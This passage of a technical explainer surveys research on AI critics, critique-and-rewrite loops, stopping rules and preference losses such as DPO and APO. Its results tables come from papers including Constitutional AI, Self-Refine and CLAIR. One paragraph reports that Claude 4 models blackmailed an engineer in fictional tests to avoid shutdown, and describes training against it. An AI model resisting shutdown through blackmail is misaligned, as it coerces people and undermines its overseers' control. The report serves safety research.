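| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 75.8 | 58.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained with RCO | 84.3 | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3-70B, untrained | 82.2 | 76.1 | 36.9 |

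RCO improved both the judge's verdicts and the number of correct answers. Human evaluators preferred its rewrites to the comparison method's by 47.5% to 27.0%, with the rest tied, but preferred its critiques by only 38.0% to 29.5%. How much people like a critique is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the rewrite.

### Truth and persuasiveness

Critique utility measures whether a judge prefers the rewrite, which is only a proxy for whether the rewrite is more correct. A critique of the leap-year answer that asks for a friendlier opening could receive the full utility of 1 and leave the date wrong. On mathematics, the judge could often recognise a correct solution because it was much stronger than most of the models that wrote the answers. When the judge lacks the information to check a fact, the critic can get its reward only by making the answer more appealing.

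Higher critic utility did not always come with more accurate answers. The untrained 70B critic had a lower overall utility than the 8B critic trained with RCO, but it led to more correct answers on both mathematics tests. RCO training raised the utility of another critic, UltraCM-13B, on question answering from 63.8% to 88.4%, while accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, went from 56.0% to 55.6%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 57.2% to 64.4% with the same critic, so training did not only make its critiques more persuasive. Utility and accuracy were measured on different sets of questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

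One remedy is to use several critics. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes MultiCritique, in which four models list the flaws in each answer, with each flaw's location, severity and a suggested correction. GPT-4 then sorts these points by quality, discards or corrects the bad ones, and merges the rest into one critique. Models trained on the merged critiques scored 5.17 out of 10 for critique quality, against 5.07 for models trained on GPT-4's critiques alone. After revision, they also got more mathematics and coding answers right, 20.9% against 18.4%. Pooling helps when one model spots an error that the others miss, but GPT-4 may still discard a correct objection that it judges to be wrong.

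Lan and colleagues then trained the critic further on pairs of better and worse critiques. Four small models wrote 32 rewrites from each critique, and the team kept a pair only if the better critique led to rewrites with a higher average score. GPT-4 rated the critic's critiques at 5.71 before this stage, 6.07 after training on the filtered pairs, and only 4.84 after training on unfiltered ones. But training on the filtered pairs did not increase the share of mathematics and coding answers that were right after revision (19.33% before and 19.26% after).

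Rewriting may improve polish more than accuracy in other tasks as well. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study of literary translation with nine language models, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent.

When an outside check exists, developers can reward the critic directly for correctness. Lan and colleagues did this for mathematics by scoring rewrites on whether the final answer was right. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, almost all the new systems it covers base their critiques on an outside signal, such as the result of running code or a retrieved document. An encyclopedia entry on Gregory XIII would be enough to check the leap-year answer.

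## The rewriting loop and when it stops

One round of critique and rewriting often leaves faults in an answer, so many pipelines repeat it. Developers then have to decide whether each rewrite should replace the previous version and how many rounds are enough.

### The loop as an algorithm

The loop starts with a prompt x and a candidate y₀. In round t, counting from 0, it runs as follows:

1. **Critique.** A model reads x and the current answer yₜ and writes a critique cₜ.
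2. **Rewrite.** The reviser reads x, yₜ and cₜ and writes a new version.
3. **Accept or reject.** A judge or another check decides whether the new version becomes yₜ₊₁ or the old one stays.
4. **Stop or repeat.** If the stopping rule applies, the current answer is the result. Otherwise the loop goes back to step 1.

The accepted versions y₀, y₁, …, yₙ form a chain, which is a preference chain if a judge preferred each version to the one before it. Some pipelines leave out the judge (step 3), so every rewrite replaces the previous version, even if it is worse. A round takes three model calls with a judge and two without.

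### A fixed number of rewrites

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic left out step 3 and stopped after four rewrites in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a model wrote the rest.

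In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The model then receives a ready-made instruction to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults, and it responds that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. After a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises the user against hacking. It then critiques and rewrites this new answer in the same way.

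Bai and colleagues wrote 16 such pairs of instructions, called principles and together known as the "constitution". The pipeline draws one at random for each rewrite, so one round may deal with harm in general and the next with a particular kind. Many of the 16 are similar. Using more of them did not raise the harmlessness scores, but Bai and colleagues expected it to make the rewrites more varied. They also had to put sample critiques and rewrites in the prompt, because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a rewrite, or the reverse.

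After each rewrite, a reward model trained on human comparisons scored the answers as more harmless, but a second, trained to score only helpfulness, scored them lower. When the researchers read the answers, they found the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later rewrites was less obvious. They also warn that these reward models are less reliable when their scores are high, so the case for a third or fourth rewrite is fairly weak.

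Bai and colleagues then tested whether the loop needs critiques. Small models' rewrites were more harmless with a critique than without one, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its rewrites were generally more harmless than the originals. Poor critiques probably did so little damage because the rewriting instruction already lists the kinds of harm to remove. They kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

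Although every rewrite had an original to go with it, the team did not turn them into preference pairs. It used the rewrites as targets for imitation, training a model on them with SFT and adding ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. (The paper's introduction mentions only the final rewrites, while its methods section says that the training data included the rewrites from every round.)

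The preference labels came from a separate stage. The newly trained model wrote two fresh answers to each prompt, and another model answered a multiple-choice question about which was less harmful. The probabilities it gave to options A and B became the label, so a pair could be labeled 70% to 30% rather than as a win for one answer. The team trained a reward model on these labels and human labels for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

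In tests with crowdworkers, the model trained only on rewrites was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. Reinforcement learning on comparisons between fresh answers then made it much less harmful, and it ended up less harmful than both of the other models.

### What Anthropic has since disclosed

Anthropic described the same two stages in an early post about Claude's constitution. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that its approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023. Claude now uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data, including answers in line with its values and rankings of possible answers. The 2026 post does not describe the steps.

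*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training meant to prevent behaviour that Claude 4 models had shown in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. One of the datasets consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted an answer, and a new instance of Claude then read the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely. Each answer was rewritten once, and the rewrite was not compared with the draft. The rewrites were used as SFT targets, as in 2022.

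The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on versions of this dataset that each left out one step. When the answers were not rewritten, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests, compared with 1% under the full procedure. Its rate before this training was apparently 22%, so training on the drafts alone achieved very little. Leaving out a different step, in which Claude rewrites the users' prompts, gave a rate of 2%, which was within the margin of error of the full procedure's rate.

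This is a large effect for one rewrite, but it comes from one dataset and one model. Claude models with extensive safety training wrote both the drafts and the rewrites, and a weaker reviser might add much less. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could draft and rewrite in one step.

### Letting the critic end the loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) lets the critic decide that an answer is finished. The same model does every step and needs no training, only three prompts with worked examples. The examples show the model how to write feedback that is "actionable" (it proposes a concrete change) and "specific" (it points to the words that need changing).

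In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the program should use the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the rewrite does. The reviser also receives all earlier versions and critiques, to help it avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or after four rounds.

The table gives the results for GPT-4 on six of the seven tasks.

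| Task | Measure | Original answer | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | % of comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | % of comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym for a title | % of comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a sentence | % coverage | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making a program faster | % of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
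| School mathematics | % solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The first three rows, for the conversation task, come from direct comparisons between the original and the rewrite, so the two figures in each row add up to 100. If rewriting had made no difference, both would have been about 50. Madaan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 points across all tasks and models, but this average combines the rewrite's lead in such comparisons with gains in accuracy.

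In mathematics, rewriting gained almost nothing because the critic missed most of the errors. ChatGPT solved about 75% of the problems at the first attempt but found nothing wrong with 94% of its answers. Even if it objected only to wrong answers, it still accepted about three quarters of them. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain from rewriting rose to more than 5 points.

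Bad feedback also caused most of the 35 sampled failures in programming and mathematics that the researchers read by hand. The feedback proposed the wrong fix in 61% of them and misplaced the error in 33%. The reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%. But a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, often repeated its old answer or made up a conversation even when the researchers supplied the correct feedback.

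How much the critique helps depends on the task. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback such as a request to improve the text, and 0 with no feedback. When it sped up programs, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. The programming result is closer to what Bai and colleagues found for large models, probably because a request for faster code already contains most of the information needed for the revision.

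The value of extra rounds also varies by task. Averaged over three models, the score for speeding up programs rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, then to 27.9 after two and 28.8 after three. In the concepts task, it rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7, so stopping after one round would have lost almost half of the gain. For acronyms, quality sometimes fell between rounds because a rewrite improved one aspect and made another worse. Madaan and colleagues therefore had the model score each aspect separately and used the scores to choose which version to keep.

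### Correcting the labels afterwards

Gallego accepted the single rewrite of each answer and used scores afterwards to weaken or reverse doubtful labels. In this method, called refined DPO (rDPO), a small student model trains on the pairs that Mixtral, the teacher, has written. Another model scores both answers, and the scores give the probability τ that the rewrite is better:

τ = s_new / (s_new + s_old)

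Here s_new is the score of the rewrite and s_old is the score of the original. The loss then counts the pair in both directions:

loss = −τ log σ(r_new − r_old) − (1 − τ) log σ(r_old − r_new)

The r values are the ones from the DPO loss. If τ = 1, the second term disappears and the formula is ordinary DPO with the rewrite as the chosen answer.

Suppose the rewrite scores 4 and the original 1, so τ = 0.8. The loss is then smallest when σ(r_new − r_old) = 0.8, which means a gap of log 4 ≈ 1.39. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap, but the rDPO loss rises beyond this point. If the two scores are equal, τ = 0.5 and training pulls the gap towards zero. If the original scores higher, training favours the original.

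Gallego also gives a simpler version, in which τ is 1 if the rewrite scores higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a win for the original. Ties are likely when the scorer gives only 0 for unsafe and 1 for safe, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in the safety experiment. If both answers are unsafe, the simpler version trains the student towards the unsafe original, and the first formula divides zero by zero. A developer with yes-or-no scores would do better to drop such pairs.

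The correction in rDPO still helped, raising the safety score from 0.94 with plain DPO to 0.98 for OpenHermes, and from 0.86 to 0.96 for Zephyr. In another experiment, users asked the model SOLAR for feedback on an argument and mentioned that they had written it, or that they disliked it. The share of replies with the top objectivity score was 17.1% before training, 74.2% after DPO and 83.1% after rDPO, so most of the improvement came from the pairs. Both methods also lowered GPT-4's rating of the feedback's quality from 4.60 to 4.10.

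In a third experiment, on role-playing prompts, Mixtral again did the scoring, so the teacher scored its own rewrites. GPT-4 also gave the student trained with rDPO a slightly higher average score than the one trained with DPO (4.82 against 4.70 out of 5).

### A judge after every rewrite

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses one model, Llama 3.3-70B, for every step of the loop. The model writes feedback on an answer, rewrites the answer, and then judges the two versions against each other. It scores both for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, adds up the scores and picks a winner. The pipeline swaps the positions of the two answers between comparisons to reduce position bias. If the new version wins, it goes into the next round. If it loses or seems about as good as the old one, the loop ends and the old version is kept. The loop runs for at most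 ten rounds.

The loop usually stops after a few rounds. It averaged 3.4 rounds in a test where GPT-4 preferred the final answers to the best of ten newly generated ones in 98.4% of cases. The researchers then ran the loop on 78,000 prompts and answers from the Tülu 3 training data, and most of these answers went through only one or two rewrites.

To test the judge's contribution, Cayir and colleagues compared this loop with one that accepted every rewrite. After one or two rounds, GPT-4 had no clear preference between the two loops' answers. With more rounds, it preferred those from the judged loop in up to 72.5% of cases, partly because the unjudged answers kept getting wordier. In the unjudged loop, the fifth rewrite beat the second in only 33% of comparisons, against 81% in the judged loop. The 81% is partly due to selection, since an answer reaches a fifth rewrite only if the judge has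 accepted the first four.

The judge is much less reliable at the end of the chain than at the beginning. When Cayir and colleagues repeated its comparisons ten times in random order, it always preferred the first rewrite to the original. Its agreement with its earlier verdicts dropped to 80% within four rewrites. For the last comparison, in which it had rejected the new version, agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance. If the judge chooses at random once an answer has stopped improving, it will accept one more rewrite on average before rejecting one, and at least two more in a quarter of cases. The end of a long chain may therefore contain changes that improve nothing. They suggest a vote among several judges, or a different reviser for the last rounds.

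One test, finding the correct acronym for a title, did not depend on a judge's preferences. The loop got 81.2% right, compared with 74.8% when the same model answered directly.

For the main experiment, they trained an 8B and a 70B Llama model with SFT on the final answers from the 78,000 chains, and another model of each size on the original answers. The paper's introduction reports that GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the refined answers in 70% of comparisons at 8B and 75% at 70B. The results table has lower figures, 61.6% and 68.5%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The other three judges preferred the refined version in 62% to 69% of comparisons at 8B and 69% to 72% at 70B, which fits the table's GPT-4 figures better than the introduction's. The highest of these percentages at both sizes came from Llama 3.3-70B, which had also written the refined answers.

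Scores on standard tests rose by less. The table shows them for the 8B model.

| Training of Llama 3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9 | 6.3 |
| Original Tülu answers | 34.8 | 6.9 |
| Refined answers | 37.5 | 7.5 |

The 19% increase on MT-Bench given in the abstract matches the rise from 6.3 to 7.5. The increase over training on the original answers is about 9%. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the original answers added 9.9 points, and refining them added another 2.7.

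The experiment also lacks a comparison with a small model trained on answers that Llama 3.3-70B wrote in one attempt. That model might have gained just as much, since Llama 3.3-70B wrote the refined answers too. Cayir and colleagues do show that GPT-4 prefers refined answers to such direct ones.

### Comparing the stopping rules

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two examples of stopping conditions for Self-Refine: reaching a set number of rounds and reaching a plateau in quality. Developers can detect a plateau in several ways, each using a different source of information.

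| Stopping rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rewrites | Bai and colleagues (four), Gallego (one) | Ignores whether the answer still needs work |
| Critic finds nothing to fix | Madaan and colleagues | Errors the critic misses end the loop |
| Judge refuses the rewrite | Cayir and colleagues | Verdicts become random when versions are close |
| Score reaches a threshold | The prompt repair of Lee, Lee and Chang | Some answers pass because of a grading error |
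| External test passes | The runs by Huang and colleagues that used the correct answers | Covers only what the test can check |

A fixed number of rewrites keeps compute low and predictable, and it is reasonable when nearly every original has the same serious fault, as in the experiments on harmful prompts. It suits mixed data less well because good answers are rewritten as often as bad ones. When Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to rewrite training documents, they reduced this problem with a prompt that let it copy a document unchanged if it was already good. A later step scored the results against the constitution and removed those with low scores.

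When the loop stops at a threshold score, every round gives a mediocre answer another chance to pass. With the threshold of 7 from the earlier example and a random grading error of standard deviation 1, an answer whose true quality is 6 passes a single grading about 16% of the time. If four successive versions all stay at 6 and the judge grades each independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. A developer can guard against this by grading the final version again, preferably with a different judge, before keeping it.

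An external test, where one exists, avoids most of these errors. The loop can stop when a program runs correctly or a sum matches a known result, without relying on a model's judgment. But the answer may still be badly explained, and most everyday questions have no such test. Whatever the stopping rule, developers usually also limit the number of rounds, since some answers never pass.

### Which versions to pair

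A chain of rewrites can yield several preference pairs. Suppose candidate D from the bicycle example goes through three rewrites, and the four versions have true qualities of 3, 7, 8 and 8.2. The developer can pair the first version with the last, pair each version with the next, or use all six pairs.

The first and last versions make the most reliable pair, because a judge will almost never confuse a 3 with an 8.2. But this pair combines the changes from all three rounds, including any that nobody wanted. Neighbouring versions separate the changes and give three pairs instead of one, but their labels become less reliable along the chain. With the same grading error as before, the judge's error rate rises from 24% for the 7 and the 8 to about 44% for the 8 and the 8.2. A developer who wants neighbouring pairs should probably use only the early ones, or repeat each comparison and keep the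 pairs for which the judge picks the same answer every time. The rejected rewrite at the end of a Refine-n-Judge chain could also serve as the worse answer in a pair, but the judge reverses that label half the time, so it carries almost no information.

If no judge checked the rewrites, labelling a later one "chosen" and an earlier one "rejected" may get the preference backwards. In the unjudged loop that Cayir and colleagues tested, GPT-4 preferred the second rewrite to the fifth in about two thirds of cases. Developers who run a fixed number of rounds therefore need to compare the rewrites before pairing them, or at least score them as Gallego does.

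The stopping rule also affects which preference pairs are worth having. If the loop stops when an answer passes an external test, the last version that failed and the first that passed form a natural pair, and the label is as reliable as the test. If the loop stops when the answer's grade reaches a threshold, the threshold sets a minimum grade for the final version, which is useful for choosing golden references, but it does not measure how much the last rewrite improved the answer.

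These experiments do not settle which pairs train a model best. Gallego's chains had only two versions, so pairing the first with the last was the same as pairing neighbouring versions. Cayir and colleagues had tens of thousands of chains, with the versions in each ranked by a judge, but trained only on the final answers.

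## What a model learns from the difference between two answers

What a model learns from a pair of answers determines which versions are worth pairing. The delta of a pair is the difference between its chosen and rejected answers, in quality or in a measurable feature such as length. A pair has high contrast when its answers differ only in what makes one better. A rewrite that corrects one date and copies the rest, paired with the original, has a small delta and high contrast. An excellent answer paired with a poor one that follows a different plan has a large delta but low contrast.

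### The argument for light rewrites

The argument for pairing an answer with a light rewrite starts from how DPO uses a pair. Suppose a reviser changes 1682 to 1582 in the leap-year answer and copies everything else. DPO compares the two answers' log-probabilities, each of which is a sum over tokens. The tokens before the year are the same and follow the same text, so their terms cancel. The tokens after the year are also the same but follow a different date, so their terms nearly cancel, and most of the remaining difference comes from the year.

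If another model had written the chosen answer from scratch, almost nothing in the two answers would cancel out. Training could then lower the loss by making the chosen answer's date, friendlier opening, shorter sentences or bullet points more probable, because the loss depends only on how probable the whole chosen answer has become relative to the rejected one.

The next premise is that irrelevant differences mislead the model. This is truer of some than of others. If bullet points are as common in rejected answers as in chosen ones, a taste for bullet points gains the model nothing on average. The trouble comes from differences that keep falling on the same side. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, express this as a formula:

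accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

Here p_c is the share of chosen answers with some feature, and p_r is the share of rejected answers with it. The accuracy is how often someone would correctly pick the chosen answer using only this feature, tossing a coin when both answers have it or both lack it. If 60% of chosen answers end with a summary and 10% of rejected ones do, the accuracy is 75%. More data doesn't help, because the new pairs repeat the pattern. A model can also learn shortcuts when the overall shares are equal. A feature may be typical of chosen answers in mathematics and of rejected answers in cookery, and a model that can tell the subjects apart can learn both patterns.

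The last premise is that a light rewrite leaves fewer irrelevant differences than a fresh answer does. This is plausible for a single pair but less certain across a whole dataset, because the same reviser writes every chosen answer and its habits always appear on the chosen side. Two samples from one model may differ more within a pair, but their irrelevant differences can appear in either the chosen or the rejected answer unless the judge favours them. Curci and colleagues derive their formula for answers written independently, but the algebra doesn't require independence, so the formula also covers rewrites.

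### The CLAIR experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the argument with the one-step revisions described earlier, a method they call Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). In their notation:

y_l = M(x), y_w = Reviser(x, y_l)

M is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the reviser is GPT-4-turbo. Their prompt tells the reviser to act as a teacher, "minimally improve" a student's answer, and copy every part that needs no correction. They started with 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and kept 29,000 pairs after removing rewrites that were badly formatted or changed the length too much.

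They built three more datasets from the same prompts. The table describes all four. Overlap is again the share of tokens the two answers have in common, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Overlap (%) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's rewrite of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43 | 1,108 |
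| On-policy judged | Better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39 | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judged | Better of two answers by other models | The other one | 18 | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | Fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo | Llama's answer | 24 | 1,607 |

The rewrites are heavier than the prompt suggests. The edit distance is 1,108 characters, about a long paragraph's worth of changes, and the overlap is only four points higher than for two independent samples from Llama. The "stronger preferred" data is the useful comparison because GPT-4-turbo also wrote its chosen answers and the same model produced its rejected ones, but GPT-4-turbo wrote those chosen answers from scratch instead of revising existing ones.

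The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which Llama began at about 41%. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used two versions, from June and August 2024. They trained for 18 passes through the data and tested the model after each pass. The next table covers four of their five training methods and gives the best gain for each among the 18 checkpoints, in points, with the June figure first. The team designed the APO-zero and APO-down losses.

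| Dataset | SFT on chosen answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| On-policy judged | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| Off-policy judged | −1.95 / 2.85 | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| Stronger preferred | 2.45 / 5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

CLAIR with APO-zero produced the largest gain, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. Training with DPO on fresh answers from GPT-4-turbo lowered the score by 5.00 points, even at the best checkpoint. The fresh answers were good, since a model trained to imitate them improved by 2.45 and 5.05 points. The drop came from comparing them with Llama's answers, as expected from the argument for high contrast.

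The advantage over judged pairs is much less secure. With plain DPO, CLAIR gained 0.55 points in June against 4.00 for on-policy judged pairs, and the two were about level in August, so a developer using plain DPO has no reason in these results to prefer rewrites. With APO-zero, CLAIR led the best judged data by 3.00 points in June and 0.60 in August. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints by test score also inflates every figure in the table. Averaged over all 18, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August, still ahead of the best averages for judged data (1.60 and 3.52).

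The June gain was also uneven. Accuracy on 267 trivia questions rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, which accounts for about half of the net improvement, while accuracy on 231 questions from MMLU fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, on-policy judged pairs produced a larger gain than CLAIR (7.63 points against 5.08). D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give MixEval-Hard more weight because it checks answers against known solutions, whereas AlpacaEval relies on a judge's preference.

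(One detail in the published results looks like a copying error. The June figures for imitating CLAIR rewrites and for imitating on-policy answers are identical, down to the standard deviation.)

### Which way the probabilities move

The choice of loss mattered so much because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, two outcomes had the same loss even though the chosen answer became more probable in one and less probable in the other.

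Which outcome a developer should want depends on how the chosen answer compares with what the model already writes. If it is better, the model should move towards it. If it is worse, as with many of UltraFeedback's chosen answers, the model should move away from both answers, and further from the rejected one. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) has a loss for each situation:

APO-zero: loss = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

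APO-down: loss = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

The values r_w and r_l have the same meaning as in DPO. APO-zero always pushes r_w up and r_l down. APO-down at first only lowers r_l. Once a gap opens between r_w and r_l, the first term of the APO-down loss affects r_w more strongly than the second, so the chosen answer starts to lose probability too. The gradients of both losses shrink as an answer's probability moves far from its starting value, which should make training steadier.

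The table compares the three losses for the two outcomes. Lower is better within each column.

| Change in log-probability (chosen, rejected) | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| +5, −5 | 0.313 | −0.245 | −0.109 |
| −5, −15 | 0.313 | −0.195 | −0.354 |

DPO favours neither raising nor lowering the answers' probabilities, APO-zero favours raising the chosen answer's probability, and APO-down favours lowering both. The last row still has a lower APO-zero loss than the starting point, so APO-zero does not guarantee a more probable chosen answer, but every update pushes the chosen answer's probability up.

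The MixEval-Hard results mostly follow this logic. CLAIR, which uses GPT-4-turbo rewrites that are generally better than Llama's answers, did best with APO-zero and got worse with APO-down. APO-down was best for the off-policy data, whose chosen answers are mostly from weaker models. The choice between the two mattered less for on-policy pairs, where the winner is only slightly better than the model's usual answer. On held-out pairs, DPO first raised the values of r, as APO-zero does, and then lowered them, as APO-down does. That would explain why plain DPO lost most of CLAIR's June gain.

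The "stronger preferred" data is the exception. APO-zero should suit it because its chosen answers are better than Llama's, but APO-zero lowered the score on both versions of the test. Moving the answers' probabilities in the right direction can't make up for pairs that differ in too many ways.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the variant for each pair, using a reward model to estimate whether the chosen answer beats the model's own. Other developers have since adopted APO. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), which describes how the company built a small open model, reports that APO outperformed DPO in internal tests.

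In CLAIR pairs, Llama wrote the rejected answer itself, so that answer starts out far more probable than the rewrite. Successful training raised the rewrite's probability relative to the rejected answer's, but the rejected answer was still more probable. Some newer losses drop the reference model and compare the raw probabilities, so on such pairs they would start with a large gap in favor of the rejected answer.

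### When two answers are too alike

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answers, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found that it gets worse as the two answers become more similar, and that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning.

Experiments with one-word answers showed this. In each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. Training the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. When it was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell even further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability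 went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

A model stores each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and scores the token by how well that vector aligns with the model's internal state at that point. Training on one pair moves the state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels.

In an invented example, each word has two numbers: "No" is (−3, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (3, 2). The first number represents disagreement, and it is the same for "No" and "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, 2), so the disagreement cancels out. A step in this direction adds 2 to the score of "No", takes 2 from "Never" and adds 4 to "Yes". After enough steps, "Yes" overtakes "No", even though the model has correctly learned to prefer "No" to "Never".

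Longer answers behave similarly. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w

The score compares S_w, the sum of the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of the chosen answer, with S_l, the same sum for the rejected answer. Two identical answers score 0, and answers whose vectors point in unrelated directions score far below 0. The score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures, including some based on shared tokens, did not.

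When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this. It worked better than adding a loss term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer, as DPO-Positive and several other DPO variants do.

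Light rewriting therefore makes the learning signal clearer, but it also makes it harder to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. CLAIR's rewrites changed far more than one word, so they are probably well short of the worst case. A pipeline that corrects only single dates or signs would be closer to it. Its developer could use a loss that raises the chosen answer's probability, or drop the pairs that score as most similar on CHES.

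### Learning from two weak answers

CLAIR obtains its chosen answers from a stronger model. The delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues implies that this is often unnecessary. It states that there are natural preference pairs that meet two conditions for a model M:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what M can already write, so training M to imitate it does harm or at best doesn't help.
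2. Preference training on the pair still improves M beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

The idea is that the step from the worse answer to the better one points in a useful direction, and M can continue in that direction from its starting point. The earlier experiment with UltraFeedback's weaker answers meets both conditions. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average by almost eight points, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, imitation lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it from 57.8 to 59.0.

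In a stricter test, the chosen answers came from the larger model itself and the rejected ones from the smaller model, so no chosen answer could be better than what the trained model already produced. DPO raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, imitation lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These effects are small, but the drop with reversed labels suggests that the direction of the comparison matters. The extrapolation also happens with formatting. A model trained to prefer three bold headings to two went on to write dozens.

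The large-scale test was the comparison described earlier, in which pairs from two small models, ranked only by model size, matched the Tülu 3 data. The trained model was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks and includes two other pairings.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average of Tülu-3-8B after DPO |
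|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The size-based labels for the 3B-over-1.5B pairs were fairly good, since GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's verdicts gave an average of 62.9, so the better labels did not help.

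This evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because all three models that supplied the chosen answers were better than Tülu-3-8B-SFT at competition mathematics. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on MATH and Tülu 31.2%, so Tülu's rise to 42.6% after training may be ordinary learning from a better model. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, gives clearer evidence. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solved 66.2% of its problems and Tülu 76.0%, but training on preference pairs with Qwen's answers as the chosen ones still raised Tülu to 79.8%.

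Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o grade samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average delta rose to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from another strong model (32 or 14 billion). During this training, Tülu became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers. The researchers suspect that DPO was teaching the small model to avoid good answers, which APO-zero is meant to prevent.

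### Why the teachers' errors can cancel

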